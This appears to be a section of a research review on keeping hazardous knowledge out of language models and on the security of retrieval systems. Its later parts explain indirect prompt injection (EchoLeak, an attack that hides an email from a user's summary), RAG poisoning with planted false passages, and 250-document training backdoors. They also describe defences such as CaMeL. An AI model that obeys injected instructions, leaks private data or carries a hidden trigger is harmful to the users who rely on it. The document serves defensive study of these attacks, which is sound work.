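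Unlearning is easier to reverse than filtering in most of these comparisons. Li and colleagues published WMDP together with an unlearning method called RMU, which pushes a model's internal representation of hazardous text towards a random direction. RMU became the standard for comparison and can still bring scores close to those from guessing. But when Glarou and Jaggi applied it to their filtered model, the text needed to restore the medical knowledge increased only from 100,000 tokens to 150,000.

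### Storing hazardous knowledge in removable parts

A developer may not want to destroy dual-use knowledge, because vaccine researchers and security teams need it. Several groups have tried to confine it to a part of the network that the developer can switch off. *Gradient Routing*, a 2024 paper, introduced the idea of letting training text on a chosen subject change only a designated part of the weights. It tested this on virology in a model with 0.7 billion weights.

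The approach can cope with text that a filter misses. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Spanish stories and tried to confine its knowledge of Spanish to a removable part. They left about 144 million tokens of the Spanish text, a fifth of it, unlabelled. After they removed the Spanish part, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about a million tokens. Once labelled text has taught one part of the network to handle Spanish, unlabelled Spanish mostly changes that part too.

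Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with biology articles from Wikipedia and a model of 254 million weights. Restoring the biology knowledge took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as for a model trained without biology and related subjects, and seven times as many as after RMU. They call these results a proof of concept, since the models were tiny by current standards.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, turned the idea into a system of permissions. Each layer of their model has a core that always runs and a small module for each restricted subject:

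y = C(x) + Σ mᵢ · Mᵢ(x)

Here C is the core, Mᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if the user may use that subject and 0 if not. A virologist could have the virology module switched on while everyone else uses the same model without it. The modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language.

With models of up to 5 billion weights, switching off a module worked about as well as training a separate model without that subject, and it took one training run instead of five. When the researchers labelled only half of the data, switching off modules removed more knowledge than filtering did, but the removal was far from complete. The model still predicted text on the switched-off subjects as well as an ordinary model would after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering.

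Access to a datastore can be restricted document by document, while a module covers a whole subject. But a module may hold skills as well as facts, which could make it more useful to researchers with permission to use it. FlexOlmo's modules, described earlier, give data owners a similar choice.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

These methods require a developer to train a new model. Jin, Ma and colleagues (*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, 2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge within existing models. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. Their method, REX, adds eight experts to every layer and trains them on hazardous text. It also trains the original experts to work without the new ones. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light version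 of RMU to the hazardous knowledge that remains.

They compared REX with nine unlearning methods, then fine-tuned every model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with the life sciences removed. The table gives percentage scores for REX and RMU on WMDP's biology questions.

| Model | Original | RMU, before and after fine-tuning | REX, before and after fine-tuning | REX, with experts deleted before fine-tuning |
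|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 83.2 | 44.1 → 78.3 | 32.4 → 42.8 | 63.0 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 37.4 → 82.0 | 29.6 → 55.0 | 64.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78.9 | 29.2 → 60.8 | 33.6 → 41.3 | 55.7 |

Even harmless fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge that RMU had hidden. REX did better, but for its main result the researchers reattached the hazardous experts before fine-tuning, so that those experts would absorb any related knowledge, and deleted them again at the end. Someone who downloads the finished model can't do this, because the developer has kept those experts. The last column, where the researchers deleted the experts before fine-tuning, is a better guide to what might happen after release. There, REX still beat RMU, but much of the knowledge came back.

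REX also removed some legitimate knowledge from the models. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5's score on MMLU fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, and biology and health subjects accounted for more than half of the drop.

### Would a legal filter remove the same text?

A copyright filter sorts texts by who owns them and on what terms others may use them, while a hazard filter sorts them by what they could help someone do. These criteria have little to do with each other. Most novels are protected and harmless, while a hazardous virology paper may carry a licence that lets anyone reuse it. The table shows how each filter would probably treat five kinds of text.

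| Text | Open-licence rule | Crawler opt-out rule | Hazard filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel under copyright | Removes it | Depends on the website | Keeps it |
| News story on a site that blocks AI crawlers | Removes it | Removes it | Usually keeps it |
| Hazardous paper with an open licence | Keeps it | Depends on the website | Removes it |
| Hazardous US government report | Usually keeps it | Depends on the website | Removes it |
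| Hazardous paper in a subscription journal | Removes it | Depends on the website | Removes it |

The experiments support this distinction. When O'Brien and colleagues applied their looser filter to the data for the final stage of training, the vast majority of the documents it removed came from a collection of scientific papers. Roland and colleagues took their virology text from Europe PMC, a public library of biomedical research, and some of their nuclear physics text from a US Department of Energy repository. Many papers that are free to read also have an open licence, though not all do.

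Glarou and Jaggi's experiment is the clearest example. The medical papers they used to restore the removed knowledge came from the Common Pile, the open-licence corpus that Kandpal and colleagues built. A developer that trained only on the Common Pile for legal reasons would therefore train on the same kind of text that Glarou and Jaggi had filtered out.

Such a developer could even end up with a model that has more knowledge of hazardous science. Suppose an ordinary training set has 100 billion tokens, of which 5 billion are from scientific papers. A copyright filter leaves 20 billion tokens, including 3 billion from papers. If the developer repeats this text five times to match the original length of training, the model trains on 15 billion tokens of papers instead of 5 billion. These numbers are invented, and repetition brings diminishing returns, but Kandpal and colleagues' model is strong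 on academic knowledge, which is consistent with this effect.

Excluding sites that opt out of crawling can remove papers that an open-licence rule would keep. The medical sites that Fan and colleagues left out included BioMed Central, which publishes research under open licences. They tested biomedical knowledge in general, not hazardous knowledge specifically.

None of these studies measured how much hazardous text a legal filter removes. A researcher could start by running O'Brien and colleagues' filter over the Common Pile to see how much it flags, then give the WMDP questions to models trained on open text and to models trained on ordinary text. The filter's mistakes would complicate the count. For example, it removed a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament, apparently because the article mentioned the pandemic that cancelled the event.

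Privacy filters have the same limitation. Removing people's names and addresses from a laboratory manual would not make its instructions safer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a developer removed duplicates, sensitive personal data and sexually explicit material before training, but it leaves detection tailored to specific kinds of harm to future work.

Legal pressure may also make hazard filtering harder to check. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies avoid describing their training data partly because of copyright risk. Outsiders who don't know what a company trained on can't tell how well it filtered out hazards.

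Copyright law could still help indirectly. If copyright claims lead a developer to move subscription journals into a licensed datastore, it will already have software that controls who can search them. Restricting access to the hazardous papers would then take little extra work. The developer would still have to identify those papers and remove the open-access ones from its training data, and copyright law gives it no reason to do either.

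### A filtered model can use what it reads

O'Brien and colleagues also asked filtered models 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous-biology papers, to test whether the models could use hazardous text in their input. The models did well when they could read the abstract that contained the answer. Connecting a filtered model to an unrestricted datastore would therefore undo much of the benefit of filtering.

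A method called circuit breaking helped by adding a small set of weights after training. These weights scramble the model's internal processing of hazardous text, so the model has trouble using such text even when it is in the input. Filtering and circuit breaking together resisted more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no model resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned it and gave it the relevant text.

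O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for dangerous documents can read them without a model's help, so the model may add little. This is reassuring if the reader is an expert, but a beginner could gain much more from a model that explains a difficult paper, combines it with others and answers questions about it.

Besides controlling its own datastore, a provider would have to check search results and files that users upload. If a chatbot can search the web, restricting a paper in the datastore achieves little while the same paper is on a university's website.

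### Can a model work out what it was not taught?

A capable model might reconstruct some missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford recall a mild example from 2019, when researchers found that GPT-2 had learned basic French from a few phrases that a filter had missed in English documents. A stronger model might not need such fragments if it could work out the answer from ordinary biology or chemistry.

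The evidence so far suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models get larger, but it comes from models with at most a few billion weights. The tests also mostly measure whether these models can predict specialist text or recall facts. A model of that size is unlikely to work out an unfamiliar laboratory method, so these tests can't show whether a leading commercial model could.

A developer could make such reasoning harder by filtering out related subjects too, but this would make the model less useful to students, doctors and scientists. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly harmed performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

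### Access rules and open weights

A company that hosts its own model can enforce permissions on its datastore and can also use controls that leave the knowledge in the weights. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), for example, trains a model to answer hazardous questions only after the company's software inserts a special marker, and to refuse if a user types the marker. This protection depends on the company keeping control of the input.

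A developer loses that control once it publishes a model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can insert the marker, connect their own datastore or fine-tune the model on whatever they have collected, regardless of the permissions on the developer's datastore.

For open models, keeping knowledge out of the weights is therefore more valuable than access rules, because the user at least has to find the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues think good data could be hard to get, and note that WMDP's questions and collections of papers cost more than $200,000 to make. That may be true of details that experts do not publish, but it is much less true of open-access research, which a user can download for free.

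Protein and genome models show the same weakness. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of the genome model Evo 2 trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Other researchers later fine-tuned it on those genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities.

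## How does retrieved text expose a system to attack?

Anyone whose text a system retrieves can try to attack it. An attacker can hide instructions that the model may obey or plant false facts that it may repeat. Current models resist most hidden instructions, but a few still get through, and they do much more harm when the system can send email or change files. A licensed datastore excludes text from most strangers, but it does not protect a system that also reads the open web or its users' email.

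### Why a model can mistake an article for an instruction

A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too. The model learns only through training to follow instructions in some parts and treat others as information. This training is imperfect, so the model may follow instructions that appear in a retrieved passage.

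Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the council will close the swimming pool, and the system fetches the local newspaper's story. A reader's comment below the story tells AI assistants to recommend a private gym. A person would ignore the comment, but the model may recommend the gym. This is called prompt injection, where a model wrongly obeys text in its input as an instruction.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that another person's system retrieves. Researchers had previously mostly assumed that the user would type the attack. The paper compares processing untrusted text to running a program from an unknown source. In one demonstration, Microsoft's Bing Chat read the page open in a user's browser and followed instructions hidden from the user. Attackers can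 also email such instructions to an assistant that reads mail, or place them in code that programmers reuse.

The consequences of an attack depend on what the system can do. A chatbot that only answers questions might hide a source, slant a summary or recommend a scam website. An assistant with access to email might forward private messages, or copy the attack into new messages and spread it like a computer worm. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools to target AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

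### How often hidden instructions work

The security company Gray Swan, with AI developers and government institutes, ran a public competition to test models against hidden instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent email. The attacker controlled a fake marketing email and had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit that message from its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it.

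About 3% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer. Successes kept rising in line with attempts, so the participants were not running out of attacks. They had an advantage over real attackers because they could see the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for, but each attack had only one turn in which to work.

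Developers have since published lower figures for some newer models. The table gives OpenAI's results as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), and Anthropic's results as reported by The Decoder.

| Model | Where the attack was | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
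| GPT-5.6 Sol | Typed into the chat | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hidden in content that agents process | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Typed into the chat | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Hidden in outside content | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's test, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web pages read by a browser agent | 0% |

Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol through outside content succeeded about 75 times as often as attacks through the chat. A low success rate for direct attacks is therefore weak evidence that a retrieval system is safe.

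The zero for Opus 5 comes from 129 scenarios. Even if those were a random sample of possible attacks, a true success rate of 2.3% would produce no successes about one time in twenty. Real attackers also adapt, and Dziemian and colleagues point out that new attacks have beaten defences once reported to have a 0% attack success rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark. But *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on a Gemini 4 model during realistic office tasks.

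An attack's success can depend as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 98% of the time, so the model must have resisted some attacks consistently while others needed only a few tries.

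Finished products may do worse than these figures suggest. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reports a review of 100 deployed agents in which only 11% withstood a single hostile document. Agents that write code or operate a computer were the most exposed. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that included several older and smaller models, reports that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. Attacks also disrupted the user's own task, reducing GPT-4o mini's completion rate from 77.5% to 62.6%.

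These tests mostly involve models that take actions, so they do not show how often attackers can mislead a system that only answers questions. But an attack can clearly do more damage when the system can act. A reader can check a suspicious date for the pool's closure, but cannot recall an email that an assistant has already sent, and may never learn that it sent one.

Developers are hard to compare because they test different things. VentureBeat compared their safety documents for models from the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic had published prompt injection results for four kinds of agent and OpenAI for one, while Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models.

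### Planting false facts in a datastore

Data poisoning means planting text in a training set or a datastore to change a system's output or behavior. The text does not need to contain an instruction, since a false statement may be enough. If an attacker plants a page with the false claim that a pool will close in May, a model can treat the page purely as information and still give the wrong answer.

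Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, showed how little text this takes. They chose a question, such as who runs OpenAI, and a false answer, such as Tim Cook. Each planted text then had to meet two conditions:

1. Its vector had to be close enough to the question's for the search to select it.
2. A model that read only this text had to give the false answer.

The two conditions can conflict, because a text that only repeats the question is easy to find but supports no answer. The researchers therefore wrote each text in two parts, one to get it retrieved and one to support the false claim.

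When the simulated attacker planted five texts per question, the system gave the false answer to 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions. The datastore held nearly 2.7 million genuine texts, and the attacker could not read it or query the encoder or the language model. The datastore's size offered little protection because a model receives only the few passages that best match the question, and five planted texts can fill most or all of those places.

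*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that one planted text per question could work better than earlier attacks. But *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) points out that earlier attacks commonly assumed a system that stores whole documents and searches once. Commercial systems usually split documents into passages and have a second model rank the results. Splitting can separate the part of a planted text that gets it retrieved from the part that makes the false claim. These differences make the 97% figure a poor guide to current products.

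A planted text can also do harm by pushing genuine evidence out of the retrieved results, even if the model accepts none of the text's claims. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) examines how a page that repeats the terms of a question can have this effect. If the planted page displaces the newspaper's story, the model may answer from its weights or fail to answer.

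### Poisoning the training set instead

Keeping text out of a datastore does not remove the risk of poisoning, because developers also train on text that strangers wrote. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs barely changes as the training set grows. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training set, which would make large models very hard to poison. For the study, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

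About 250 planted documents were enough to teach models of every size tested a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. This shows that a developer cannot rely on a huge training set to dilute planted documents. However, the models were much smaller than leading commercial ones, and in the main experiments the trigger made them produce gibberish, which is an easy behaviour to teach. The result does not show that 250 documents could make a model write subtly unsafe code or give a chosen false answer.

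The two kinds of attack differ in ways that matter to a developer deciding where to keep its text.

| | Poisoned datastore | Poisoned training set |
|---|---|---|
| Planted texts in these experiments | One to five for each question | About 250 for one trigger |
| When the attack takes effect | Once the system indexes or fetches the text | Once the developer trains and releases a model |
| Who receives the bad output | People who ask a related question | People whose input contains the trigger |
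| How an operator could find it | Check which passages the system retrieved for a wrong answer | Test the model, often without knowing the trigger |
| How to repair it | Delete the passages and block their source | Retrain, or attempt unlearning |

A datastore is easier to poison than a trained model, but also easier to repair. An attacker who wants to spread a rumour about today's news can plant it on a page that a chatbot will fetch within minutes. An attack on training may take months, and may fail if the developer filters out the documents. But once a poisoned model is in use, nobody may notice the problem until someone uses the trigger. With a datastore, the operator's log should still contain the planted passage, even if the attacker has deleted the page.

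Someone still has to notice false text in the datastore before it can be corrected. Local readers will soon spot a wrong date for a pool closure, but a false claim about an obscure medicine could remain in use for a long time. Moving text from training to a datastore also leaves the encoder open to attack through its own training data.

### Leaks from private and licensed collections

Retrieved text can also help an attacker steal other text from the same system. In 2025 security researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files. An attacker could email hidden instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it could retrieve the email alongside confidential documents and send information from them to the attacker. Cross notes that the attack needed no action from the victim. Microsoft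 fixed the flaw before the researchers published it.

Attackers who cannot read a company's private datastore can still add text to it by sending messages. Google warns that emails, shared documents and calendar invitations can all carry instructions to send out a user's data.

Document permissions for each user also limit this kind of theft, because an attacker who hijacks a hospital nurse's AI assistant can reach only the files the nurse is allowed to open. A finance director's assistant can reach far more. If the files contain personal data, the leak may also breach the operator's duties under privacy law.

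Users may also copy the contents of a licensed datastore. Someone could ask a chatbot for one passage of an article after another until they had the whole text. An operator can make this harder by capping how much of each article it shows each user over time, much as Google restricted its book snippets. Exposing only the vectors would not be safe, since researchers have recovered short texts from their vectors almost word for word.

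### Training models to ignore instructions in documents

Developers try to train models to use retrieved text as evidence without following instructions in it. They put attacks in training examples and reward the model for continuing with the user's task. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's work on this problem, which includes testing Gemini with attacks that adapt to its defences.

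OpenAI automated the process by training an attacking model, GPT-Red, and using its injections to train GPT-5.6. The new model became highly resistant to GPT-Red, but this is weaker evidence that it can resist other attackers. In OpenAI's indirect tests, 3.77% of attacks still succeeded.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. Variety in the training examples probably matters more than quantity, because a large collection may contain essentially the same attack thousands of times, and a model can learn to recognise that attack without learning the general rule.

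This training is also limited because a model that ignored every instruction in retrieved text would be much less useful. Users sometimes want an assistant to obey a document, as when they tell it to follow the steps in a repair manual. The training doesn't protect against false facts either, so a model that separates evidence from instructions perfectly can still rely on a planted page about the swimming pool.

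### Limiting what retrieved text can trigger

A developer can instead assume that some attacks will fool the model and restrict what happens next. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed a design called CaMeL, which divides the work:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program asks for, such as a date. It cannot use any tools.
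3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of information came from, and blocks any step that the operator's rules forbid.

If a web page contains an instruction to email a confidential file to a stranger, the instruction has no effect, because the model that reads the page cannot send email and the program has no step that sends it. This protection comes from ordinary software and does not depend on the model detecting the attack.

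CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. It suits predictable tasks best, because if a user asks an assistant to do whatever an email requests, the plan has to depend on untrusted text. A planted page can still supply a wrong date, since reporting a date is a permitted step.

Simpler restrictions help too. An operator can make an assistant ask before it sends a message, prevent it from contacting unfamiliar websites, or remove its access to private files while it reads the web. A theft like EchoLeak requires hostile text, private data and a way to send that data out, so removing any one of them stops it. If the assistant asks for approval too often, though, busy users may approve its requests without reading them.

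Google combines several of these methods, but Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a technical problem "you 'solve' and move on". According to The Decoder, OpenAI has also acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Checking the text for poison

Software can check for planted text before the model relies on it, though false facts are harder to spot than instructions. Zou and colleagues tried rewording the user's question and flagging passages that were unusually hard for a language model to predict, but neither defense stopped their attack well enough.

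Newer detectors look for other signs. *RevPRAG* (2024) uses activity inside the model to judge whether an answer is based on poisoned text, which requires access that customers of a commercial model usually lack. *RAGuard* (2026) trains the search component to resist attacks and then checks the text it retrieves. This check substantially raises costs for anyone who pays per use of a model. Handling several planted texts that support one another remains an open problem. On a medical collection, attackers fooled the trained search component about as often as an ordinary one, although low scores overall make that result hard to interpret.

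One attacker can write several passages that support the same false claim, so counting passages is not enough to corroborate it. An operator would do better to require support from publishers that are independent of one another. That works for a council decision covered by several newspapers, but it would reject a true story that only one local reporter had found.

### Is a licensed datastore safer than the open web?

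Limiting a datastore to articles from contracted publishers prevents the easiest attack, in which a stranger publishes a web page and waits for a system to find it. The operator knows who supplied each article, can inspect it before adding it, and can hold the publisher to account. The operator can also store a fixed copy, whereas the owner of a web page can change the text after the operator checks it.

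But the benefit comes from controlling who can write to the collection. A licence doesn't guarantee that control, so a collection with little copyright risk can still be easy to poison. Google reportedly pays for access to Reddit, where almost anyone can post. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, which is a major source for open-licence corpora. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could maliciously edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents in time for a copy to include the changes.

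Newspaper pages also contain text the newspaper did not write, including readers' comments and advertisements. An operator should remove these before indexing an article, or receive the article in a feed without them. The remaining risks are attacks by insiders or by hackers who break into a publisher's system, and honest mistakes in the reporting. A successful attack on a trusted publisher could be especially damaging, since an operator may check that publisher's text less carefully and readers are more likely to believe it.

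None of these experiments compared a licensed collection with the open web, so the size of the licensed collection's security benefit is unknown. It is probably large for a system that reads nothing else and small for one that also searches the web, reads email or accepts uploaded files, because a single hostile passage can affect how the model uses everything in its input. An operator that needs both the licensed collection and the web could answer from the collection where possible, and turn off the system's access to private data and its ability to send messages whenever it has to read the web.
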